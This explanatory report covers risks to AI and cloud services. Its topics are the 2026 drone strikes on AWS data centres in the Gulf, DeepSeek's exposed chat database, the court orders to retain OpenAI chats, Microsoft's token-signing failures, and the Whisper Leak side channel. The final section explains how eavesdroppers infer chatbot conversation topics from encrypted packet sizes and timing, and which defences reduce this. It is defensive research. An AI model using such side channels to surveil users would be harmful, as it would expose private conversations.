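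Errors then rose in one availability zone in Bahrain at 05:56 UTC on 2 March. AWS first called this a "localized power issue". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the AWS status messages, shows that AWS did not mention drones until 00:22 UTC on 3 March. The Stack counted nearly 36 hours between AWS's first report of trouble in the region and that message.

AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down near a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

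Two of the three availability zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two and were also impaired. Customers in both countries had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the website they use to manage them.

### From "at least a day" to permanent loss

On 2 March AWS expected the Bahrain repairs to take at least a day. On 23 March it confirmed that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). Another Iranian strike reportedly damaged its Bahrain operations at the start of April, one day after the Revolutionary Guard threatened American companies (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). An internal Amazon memo seen by Kantrowitz (2026) described zones in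 both countries as "hard down". AWS later suspended billing and warned that repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware.

In its final assessment on 15 September, AWS said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's three zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that a second Bahrain zone had failed in April and taken the whole region offline. In the UAE, AWS was still working on the other two zones, including the one that had run normally in March. It gave no date for restoring service there and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

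AWS also said most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It did not say how many had lost data.

### Who lost service

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for 48 hours. The bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption but did not mention AWS, and The National (2026) could not establish whether the app's outage was connected to AWS. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

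The clearest record of harm to AI services comes from Snowflake, which lists "AI and ML" among a dozen affected parts of its UAE platform. Users might have been unable even to sign in, which would have put its AI tools out of reach even if the models still worked. Claude also had a major worldwide outage at about this time, which some people blamed on the drones. The blogger Vonng argues that a sudden rise in demand caused it, because Claude recovered gradually, as a service does when it adds capacity, rather than as one does after losing machines. That evidence is indirect, but a strike on two Gulf regions would also be an odd explanation for a worldwide outage.

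### What availability zones are designed for

AWS places the zones of one region up to 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) apart. Each zone has its own power and cooling, and the company avoids updating them all at once. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the shared disasters that the design is meant to withstand. The list covers failures of power, water or fibre cables, as well as earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not military attack.

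The zones cannot be much further apart because of synchronous replication, in which a database confirms a change only after storing it in more than one zone. If one zone burns down, another already has every confirmed change. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometres apart takes at least one millisecond. Waiting for a site 5,000 kilometres away would add at least 50 milliseconds to every change. Copies in distant regions therefore usually lag, and a customer who switches to one may lose the latest changes.

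Suppose each of three zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of action on any given day. If the failures are independent, two or more zones will be out on the same day about 3 times in a million days, or once in 900 years. This calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because an attacker can choose to hit several zones on the same day. The distance between zones gives little protection, since a drone that has flown across the Gulf can usually fly another 60 miles.

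One surviving zone in three is often not enough to keep a database running. Many databases accept a change only when a majority of their copies agree, so that two halves of a broken network cannot each record a different bank balance. A database with three copies can keep running after losing one, but not after losing two, because the last copy cannot form a majority. AWS engineers spent the first days repairing database tables and changing the storage software to work with what remained. New files soon became readable again, but many older ones depended on machines in the damaged buildings.

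AWS said the damage in Bahrain eventually spread across several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, had already described an AWS outage that took down all three zones of a region at once, but that outage did not destroy the buildings, so customers could expect to get their data back.

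### Moving out

When a region fails, a customer needs a copy of its data elsewhere, servers to run on, permission to use them and a way to redirect users to the new site. AWS expects customers to arrange much of this themselves. For its basic rented servers, it makes them responsible for all the necessary resilience work, including spreading the servers over several locations.

Customers who had not prepared before the strikes found it difficult to start afterwards. AWS urged them to leave, but admitted that its own backup and migration tools were impaired. According to an affected software company's status notices, collected in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), AWS also limited how many new servers anyone could start in the UAE. To avoid making matters worse, it suspended the automatic deletion of old backups where it could. Customers with recent copies in Europe could mostly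 ignore these problems, but those that had chosen nearby Bahrain as the backup for the UAE had both regions disrupted within a day.

### Laws that keep data in the country

The best place for a UAE bank's backup may be abroad, but keeping it there could be illegal. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) requires every bank to keep its master records inside the country. A bank that wants to share confidential customer data abroad needs the central bank's approval and the customer's written consent. A bank with a million customers cannot collect consent from all of them during an emergency such as a data centre fire. Branches of foreign banks can get an exemption that lets them keep only a daily copy in the UAE, so some of them may have been better protected than local banks.

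Within days, the UAE's central bank issued short-term permissions for banks to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Semafor found no similar easing elsewhere in the Gulf. Unlock Blockchain reports that banks could also apply to put recovery systems abroad, but only case by case and without a permanent change to the rules. Salesforce, an American business software company, made extra backups of its UAE customers' data in Sweden (Outage Roundup, 2026).

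These laws are meant to keep banks' records out of reach of foreign courts and governments. But keeping the records in the country can make them unavailable if its data centres are attacked. Encrypting a copy abroad and keeping the key at home would reduce the legal risk, but the copy would be readable only if the key survived the attack. As another compromise, Estonia placed copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the premises protections similar to an embassy's.

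A bank could also stay within the law by using a second cloud provider in the UAE, where Microsoft, Google and Oracle have facilities too. That would have helped in March, when the reported damage was to Amazon's buildings, but all four companies' facilities there are within range of the same weapons.

### Workloads that need AI chips

A large model needs specialised chips, whereas an ordinary web application can restart on almost any server. A company that reserved such chips in the UAE cannot assume that Frankfurt or Mumbai has any to spare. Justin Copie, who heads a company that resells AWS services, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce capacity for AI inference is. CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) reports that cloud providers were looking for urgent capacity in four Indian cities within days of the strikes, though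 mainly for essential work such as banking. An information technology professor quoted by Fortune (2026) said that, in general, losing one site matters little, but losing several can leave too little capacity for all the work.

A business that only sends prompts to a hosted model is in a better position, because the AI company can answer from any region with spare chips. But the business still needs its own documents and customer records, and a prompt that contains a bank's confidential data may be subject to the same location rules as the database the data came from.

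### Would dispersal have helped?

Spreading servers across many sites limits the loss from a single strike. If a company keeps 300 racks in three buildings of 100 each, two successful drones can disable 200 racks. If it keeps each rack at a separate site, the same two drones can disable only two, and an attacker would have to find and hit another 198 sites to do the same damage. Dispersal also makes each site a less valuable target, but this helps AI less than other computing, because a single rack of advanced AI chips can cost millions of dollars, far more than a long-range drone.

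Fewer attackers would also have had a reason to strike a small site. Iran said it attacked Amazon because of the company's work for the American military, but the same buildings served customers with no part in the war. A Dubai clinic running a model on its own server would not have shared a building with Amazon.

Small sites are weaker in other ways. Fences and guards did not stop the drones, so lacking them makes little difference in an air attack, but it does make a small site easier to burgle or sabotage. Few offices have the generators and fuel to run for several days without mains power. The sites may also share an internet exchange, an electricity substation or a few undersea cables, and an enemy who cannot find 300 server cupboards can attack those instead. A model on a laptop would still work without the network, but if the power failed too, it would stop when the battery ran out.

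Access to distant data centres probably protected AWS customers better than many local sites would have. Careem recovered overnight by moving from one centralised region to others, which was possible because a large provider has data centres on several continents. A company with one server in its own Dubai office would have been less likely to be hit, but could not have moved its service elsewhere afterwards unless it had also paid for a copy abroad. For stored data, an encrypted backup in another country is much cheaper than 300 small sites and protects against fire and theft as well as war.

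Some AI work cannot be spread out in this way. In May 2025 the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data centre complex. OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt, enough for 10,000 edge sites of 100 kilowatts each. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that, more than a year later, no one had signed a lease.

Training the largest models is especially hard to spread across many sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. That takes almost half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. Developers can exchange results less often, or link a few large campuses with dedicated fibre, but neither method makes it practical to train on thousands of small sites instead. Running a finished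 model is easier to spread out. A small open-weight model fits on a laptop, while the largest ones need a group of linked chips, which a medium-sized data centre can house.

The big sites therefore need air defence, stronger buildings or a safer location. UAE officials are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. A training run can survive the loss of its building if the developer regularly saves the weights elsewhere, though the developer would need to find replacement chips.

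### Data centres as military targets

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come". Kahn (2026) reports that he expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common, in the Middle East and elsewhere, as AI becomes more important. Regional analysts told EnterpriseAM that data centres now rank alongside pipelines as strategic infrastructure. Tech Newsday reports that the developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments in the region after the strikes.

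Most organisations far from a war are much more likely to face an ordinary technical failure than a drone strike. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes the strikes but attributes the year's major failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. In October, for example, a faulty underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones and disrupted services for about six hours. Google's customers got their service back the same day, but some of Amazon's will never get their data back, so even a small chance of an attack can justify paying for a copy of the data in another country.

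## Stored chats and signing keys at DeepSeek, OpenAI and Microsoft

A backup abroad would have saved the files that Amazon's customers lost in the Gulf, but every extra copy is another place where someone can read them. Stored data can leak without damage to the building. DeepSeek accidentally left a database of users' chats open to the internet. A court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. Hackers obtained a Microsoft key that could open almost any mailbox in the company's business email service.

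### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The attention led researchers at Wiz, which later found the flaw in Nvidia's container software, to check how well DeepSeek protected its systems. Within minutes they found an open database.

Wiz reports that its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. Web traffic normally enters a server through two numbered entry points, ports 80 and 443. The researchers also tried other ports and found two open ones, 8123 and 9000. These led to a database that required no password and ran on ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store logs. A page built into ClickHouse let any visitor type database commands into a browser, and one short command listed all the tables.

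One table held more than a million log entries from 6 January 2025 onwards. They included chats in plain text, details of internal systems and API keys, which let programs use DeepSeek's services. A visitor had full control of the database. Depending on the server's settings, they might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the machine, but Wiz did not try this, for ethical reasons.

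DeepSeek secured the database "promptly" after Wiz reported it, though Wiz does not say how many hours that took. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025), so the log covered about three weeks at most. The number of people affected is unknown and cannot be worked out from the number of log entries, because one chat can produce many entries and some entries record only technical events. Wiz found the database within minutes, and a criminal would not have needed much longer, but it is unclear whether anyone else found it first.

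TLS could not have prevented this, because it protects a chat only in transit. A business could have kept its chats out of DeepSeek's log by hosting R1 itself, since DeepSeek had published the model's weights.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York handles them together. The publishers say ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles to users, and the best evidence of that would be in users' chats. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, so the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI stop erasing chats.

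Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages the exchange of evidence, refused a blanket order to keep chats in January 2025. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws give them a right to it. By May the company had not said whether it would keep these chats without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, therefore required OpenAI to keep all chat logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

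According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. Someone asking about a lump under their skin on a free account could not keep that chat out of the archive. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts.

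Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it said it would keep storing some chats from April to September, but no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the middle of that month were still in the 30-day wait before permanent deletion when the order came.

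Suppose a user starts five chats a day and deletes them all the same evening. With 30-day deletion, OpenAI holds about 150 of them at any time. The order lasted 136 days and also covered chats from the 30 days before it, so by the end of September OpenAI would have held 166 days of chats, or 830. An intruder at that point would have found more than five times as many of this user's chats as before the order. The amount of data at risk is the number of chats per day times the number of days they are kept, so a retention rule can matter as much as the size of the service.

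OpenAI says it stores the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can open, so the order did not make anyone's chats public. But for more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted, because of a lawsuit that did not involve most of them.

### Twenty million chats as evidence

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of chats. They first asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, according to the motion that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed in July. OpenAI later refused to hand over the whole sample and offered to search it and produce only the relevant chats. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million with personal details removed.

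OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as a random selection of consumer chats, with no business or API customers. The full collection contained tens of billions of chats. If it contained 40 billion, each chat had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, and someone who started one chat a day for those two years had about a 30% chance that at least one was selected.

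Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang had found sufficient: the reduction to 20 million chats, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. OpenAI says only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would have access. These measures greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it. Even with her name deleted, the only children's doctor in a small town might be recognised by a colleague from her description of a quarrel with her employer.

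Redacting chats more heavily makes them less useful as evidence. An AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025, or nearly a thousand per chat. Wang called the sample unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

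The July motion asks the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They say that more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample had disappeared, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. They also say OpenAI already had a set of 78 million de-identified chats when it told the court it had no practical way to search its logs. OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). If the publishers are right, some users got the deletion they had asked for only because OpenAI disobeyed the court.

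The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December. OpenAI says it has complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats. The copyright dispute is also undecided. In early November it was awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Other AI companies face similar demands. Anthropic agreed to produce five million chats in a separate case, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company could not read them. That would protect stored chats,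 but a cloud service would still have to decrypt each message somewhere, because a model needs readable text to answer a question.

### How a signed token proves identity

A court order or a careless administrator usually exposes one company's stored data at a time, but someone who obtains the signing keys a cloud provider uses to verify its users' identities can access many customers' data at once.

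Someone who signs in to a cloud service can open their mail, files and calendar after typing a password once, because the login system issues a token, a short digital pass that the browser sends to each service. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* shows a decoded Microsoft token. Its fields include the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the customer organisation and an expiry time, followed by a signature.

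To make the signature, the login system calculates a fingerprint *h* of the token's text, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then computes *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, where *d* is a secret number called the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. A mail server that receives the token computes *s*ᵉ mod *n*, where *e* is a public number. If the result equals the token's fingerprint, the signature is genuine.

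A small example uses *n* = 33, *d* = 7, *e* = 3 and a fingerprint of 4. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, the signature is 16. The mail server calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the fingerprint. Real systems work the same way, but their keys have hundreds of digits and they also pad the fingerprint.

The mail server can check a token without knowing the user's password or contacting the login system, which makes the method fast enough for a billion users. But anyone who has *d* can sign a valid token for any user. They don't need the password or the code sent to the user's phone, and changing the password doesn't lock them out.

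### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes what happened to one such key. The Board was a US government body of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes. Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys rarely and by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The 2016 key was due to be retired in March 2021 but was still valid two years later. Microsoft had no automatic alerts about old keys.

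In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key to forge tokens. The Board reports that the group has ties to the Chinese government. A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted the forged tokens for business mailboxes too, which gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

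The group used this power selectively. It entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of access to individual emails. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a more expensive licence. The team saw odd activity on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not realise until 26 June that someone was forging tokens. By 3 July it had revoked the key, fixed the token-checking software and replaced other signing keys.

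Microsoft had investigated 46 theories but still did not know how the key had left its systems when the Board finished its review in March 2024. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when software fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

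### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

Two years later, Dirk-jan Mollema, the Dutch researcher who published the decoded token, found a way into customers' accounts that required no stolen key. Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations, gives each customer its own compartment, called a tenant. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" when they communicated with one another on a user's behalf. Microsoft signed these tokens, which lasted 24 hours and could not be revoked. A service could put one inside a second, unsigned token that named the user it was acting for.

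Mollema obtained an Actor token in his own test tenant and changed the tenant number in the outer token to another tenant's. He expected Azure AD Graph, an old interface to Entra ID, to refuse it. The interface replied that the user did not exist, which meant it had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. When he supplied the internal number of a real user there, the interface returned the data. The same method worked for a Global Admin, an account with control over the whole tenant.

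Services have to check more than the signature, as the two cases show.

| What the service should check | 2023 key theft | 2025 Entra ID flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Did a Microsoft key sign the token? | Yes, but the attackers had the key | Yes, Microsoft had signed the inner token |
| May this key sign for this kind of account? | No, but Exchange Online accepted it | Yes |
| Does the token come from the right tenant? | The attackers could forge this detail | No, but Azure AD Graph accepted it |

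An attacker would have needed only the target's tenant number, which is public, and one user's internal number. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, so guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a quicker route, because when one organisation invites someone from another, its directory stores the guest's internal number. An attacker could have used that number to enter the guest's home organisation, then repeated the step with the guests listed there. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have collected enough numbers within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world. He tested the steps only in his own tenants.

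The victim's tenant kept no log of directory reads made through this interface, although it usually logged changes. Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse, which is somewhat reassuring but would be more so if the system had kept full logs.

### What on-device models and edge servers would change

A model running on the user's phone would have avoided both the DeepSeek leak and the OpenAI order, provided the app did not upload its chats. A court can still order someone to hand over their phone, but it has little reason to do that to people unconnected with a copyright case, and it would have to order each of them separately. The single order to OpenAI affected hundreds of millions of users.

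OpenAI's customers with zero data retention got much of the same protection while still using the cloud. Storage was the problem in both cases. An office server that keeps every prompt for five years is worse in this respect than a cloud service that keeps none. Cloud customers have to trust the provider's promise not to store anything, although some services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, use special hardware to make that promise easier to check.

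Edge servers offer less protection against a forged token. Suppose a hospital runs a model on a server in its basement, but its doctors sign in through Entra ID. Before July 2025, an attacker using Mollema's method could have created an account in the hospital's tenant, given it administrator rights, and used it to sign in to the server and open the chats stored there. Mollema does not discuss edge servers, but he points out that such an account could give access to any application that relies on the tenant's logins.

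The hospital could run its own login system instead. A stolen Microsoft key would then be useless against it, but its staff would have to protect their own signing key. The Russian hackers who entered American government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020 stole such keys from some victims' own login servers. Each of those keys gave access to one organisation's accounts, whereas Microsoft's gave access to almost everyone's.

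A large provider can get some of this benefit by dividing its customers into groups with separate keys. Microsoft does this for its national clouds, the separate versions it runs for some governments. Mollema could not test them, but thinks a token from the ordinary cloud probably would not have worked there. With more groups, the provider would have more keys to protect and replace, and organisations in different groups would find it harder to share files.

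### The case for the large provider

Mollema reported the Entra ID flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer within three days. Customers didn't have to install anything, whereas a flaw in privately run servers stays open on each one until its administrator installs an update.

Microsoft's central records helped it identify victims in 2023. After the State Department raised the alarm, Microsoft could search for the same forged tokens across its systems, and it found 21 other victim organisations. According to the Board, no one else could have identified most of the victims. Microsoft also had enough specialists to assign a team to each of its 46 theories, which a hospital could not do. But it was less good at notifying victims. Some took its warnings for spam, and Don Bacon, a congressman whose email the group had read, thought the message asking him to change his password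 might be fraudulent.

Large companies also get free security help from outsiders. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was famous, and Mollema studies Microsoft's login system because so many organisations depend on it. Neither is likely to warn a dental practice that its database is open. However, outsiders were the first to notice all three technical failures, which suggests that the companies' own specialists were not looking hard enough.

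The Board found that Microsoft's major competitors already had protections that Microsoft lacked. This supports large providers in one respect, because it shows that centralised hosting did not make Microsoft's failure inevitable. Joyce (2024), who was a member of the Board, credits Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to improve since then, including its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Practical 365's *Death by Token* is less positive and notes that the Entra ID flaw went undetected throughout that programme.

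Customers cannot easily judge such claims. Cloud providers do not always disclose the flaws they fix when customers have nothing to install, so a provider that fixes a hundred serious flaws without disclosing them can look safer than one that discloses ten. The Board recommended that providers be more open about flaws and include basic security logs at no extra charge. The State Department had the log that revealed the 2023 intrusion only because it held a premium licence.

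Large companies can also afford to fight legal demands. OpenAI challenged the retention order within weeks and resisted handing over the 20 million chats for months, whereas a small firm might have complied with the first demand. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to resist, since the chats might contain evidence against it. In another case, a provider might find it cheaper to hand over its customers' data than to defend it. An organisation that keeps its own records can decide for itself whether to fight.

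## Whisper Leak: reading encrypted AI traffic along the network path

DeepSeek's open database exposed stored chats, but chats can also leak information in transit, because TLS leaves the sizes and times of messages visible. In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper can often use these to tell whether someone is asking a chatbot about a particular topic. They called the attack Whisper Leak.

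The attacker is a passive network observer, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on a café's Wi-Fi. How much edge computing helps depends on where the leak arises and where the observer is.

### How a streamed answer leaks

Most services wrap each token of a streamed answer in its own small message, and TLS encrypts that message. The ciphers that TLS normally uses today add a constant number of bytes *C*:

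size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from Workers AI, its service for running models. A user asked about Portugal, and the model's first two tokens, "Port" and "ug", travelled in packets of length 95 and 93. Subtracting 91 from each gives 4 and 2, the number of letters in each token. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token, so an eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from the next one's to find the new token's length. Researchers call this kind of leak a side channel because the information escapes through the system's behaviour rather than its intended output.

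Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) were the first to reconstruct text from token lengths, in *What Was Your Prompt?*. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, can be completed grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways. The team therefore trained one language model to guess an answer's first sentence from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before it. They trained both models on sample answers from the chatbot under attack, because chatbots tend to reuse certain phrases.

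This method accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and correctly identified the topic of 55%. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude all had the leak at the time. Cloudflare reproduced the team's examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models. It also noted that an eavesdropper cannot check which reconstructions are right. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the leak, but it fixed Workers AI immediately by adding a string of random length to every message.

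### The Whisper Leak experiment

An eavesdropper can learn the topic of a conversation without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) chose one target topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. As background noise, they also sent each model 11,716 unrelated Quora questions once each, for a total of up to 21,716 queries per model. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two queries were identical, because a provider might answer a repeated query faster from a stored copy.

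The researchers recorded the size and arrival time of each encrypted message and trained three kinds of classifier to separate the target topic from the noise. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, reads a sequence in order. The third, BERT, is a small language model, which they adapted to read sizes and times instead of words. They kept 20 of the 100 target questions out of training and tested the classifiers on those.

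Two measures describe the results. Recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve combines both measures across all levels of strictness. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% in this test.

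| Model | Best score | Estimated tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 4.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 1 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 55.3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.5% | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 2.2 |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%. Their detailed results show only 13 at 98% or above and another four between 97.1% and 97.8%, but the difference hardly matters. The three Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and the two Amazon Nova models between 71% and 78%. Gemini's scores were probably lower because it sends many tokens in one message. Grouping tokens can't explain Amazon's scores, because Nova Pro sent its tokens one at a time. For most models, message sizes revealed much more than timing did.

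The test was fairly easy in one respect. Most of the 100 target questions are rewordings of "Is money laundering illegal?", so the answers were probably similar in length and structure. A classifier could have learned to recognise short legal explanations in general, and few of the noise questions would produce one. Someone asking whether tax evasion is a crime might also be flagged. On the other hand, the classifiers saw only one exchange per conversation, and their scores were still rising as the researchers added training data. A real eavesdropper could collect far more data and observe conversations with many turns.

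### Finding one conversation in ten thousand

Almost half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be on a real network, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. In its public account, Microsoft describes this as "no false alarms" but warns that the figures are projections from limited data.

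Precision depends on how common the topic is:

precision = recall × share / (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Here "share" is the proportion of conversations that are about the target topic, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of other conversations that the classifier flags. Suppose a network carries 1,000 conversations about money laundering and 10 million about other things, and the classifier flags 10% of the money-laundering conversations, which is 100.

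| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 4,268 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 781 | about 12,800 | 0.8% |

For even half the flags to be correct, the classifier can wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations. To show that it is this accurate, researchers have to test it on a very large number of ordinary conversations.

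McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many noise questions they kept for testing, but their precision figures imply the number. Several models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, and several others have 2.3% at 10% recall. Both figures fit exactly one false alarm among 2,343 noise questions, which is 20% of the 11,716 noise questions and the same proportion as the researchers held out of the target questions.

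A projected precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier made no mistakes on about 2,343 noise questions. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no mistakes on *n* questions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so making no mistakes on 2,343 questions can't rule out a rate as high as 1 in 781. At 10% recall, the true precision could be anything from about 0.8% to 100%. Making no mistakes on all 11,716 noise questions would only have shown that precision was at least about 4%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 noise questions with no mistakes.

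The sample is too small to show that an internet provider could pick out everyone who asks about money laundering with almost no false alarms. The attack is more worrying when the eavesdropper already suspects a small group. If 1 in 100 of the group's conversations concerned the topic, a classifier with 10% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,343 would have a precision of 70%. Microsoft is most concerned about governments looking for people who discuss protests, banned material, elections or journalism. Such a government might tolerate many false alarms, because it could use the flags only to decide whom to watch more closely.

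### Padding, batching and decoys

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, mainly on versions of GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting decoy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested, but it makes the text appear in small jumps. Decoy messages keep the stream smooth but double or triple the traffic.

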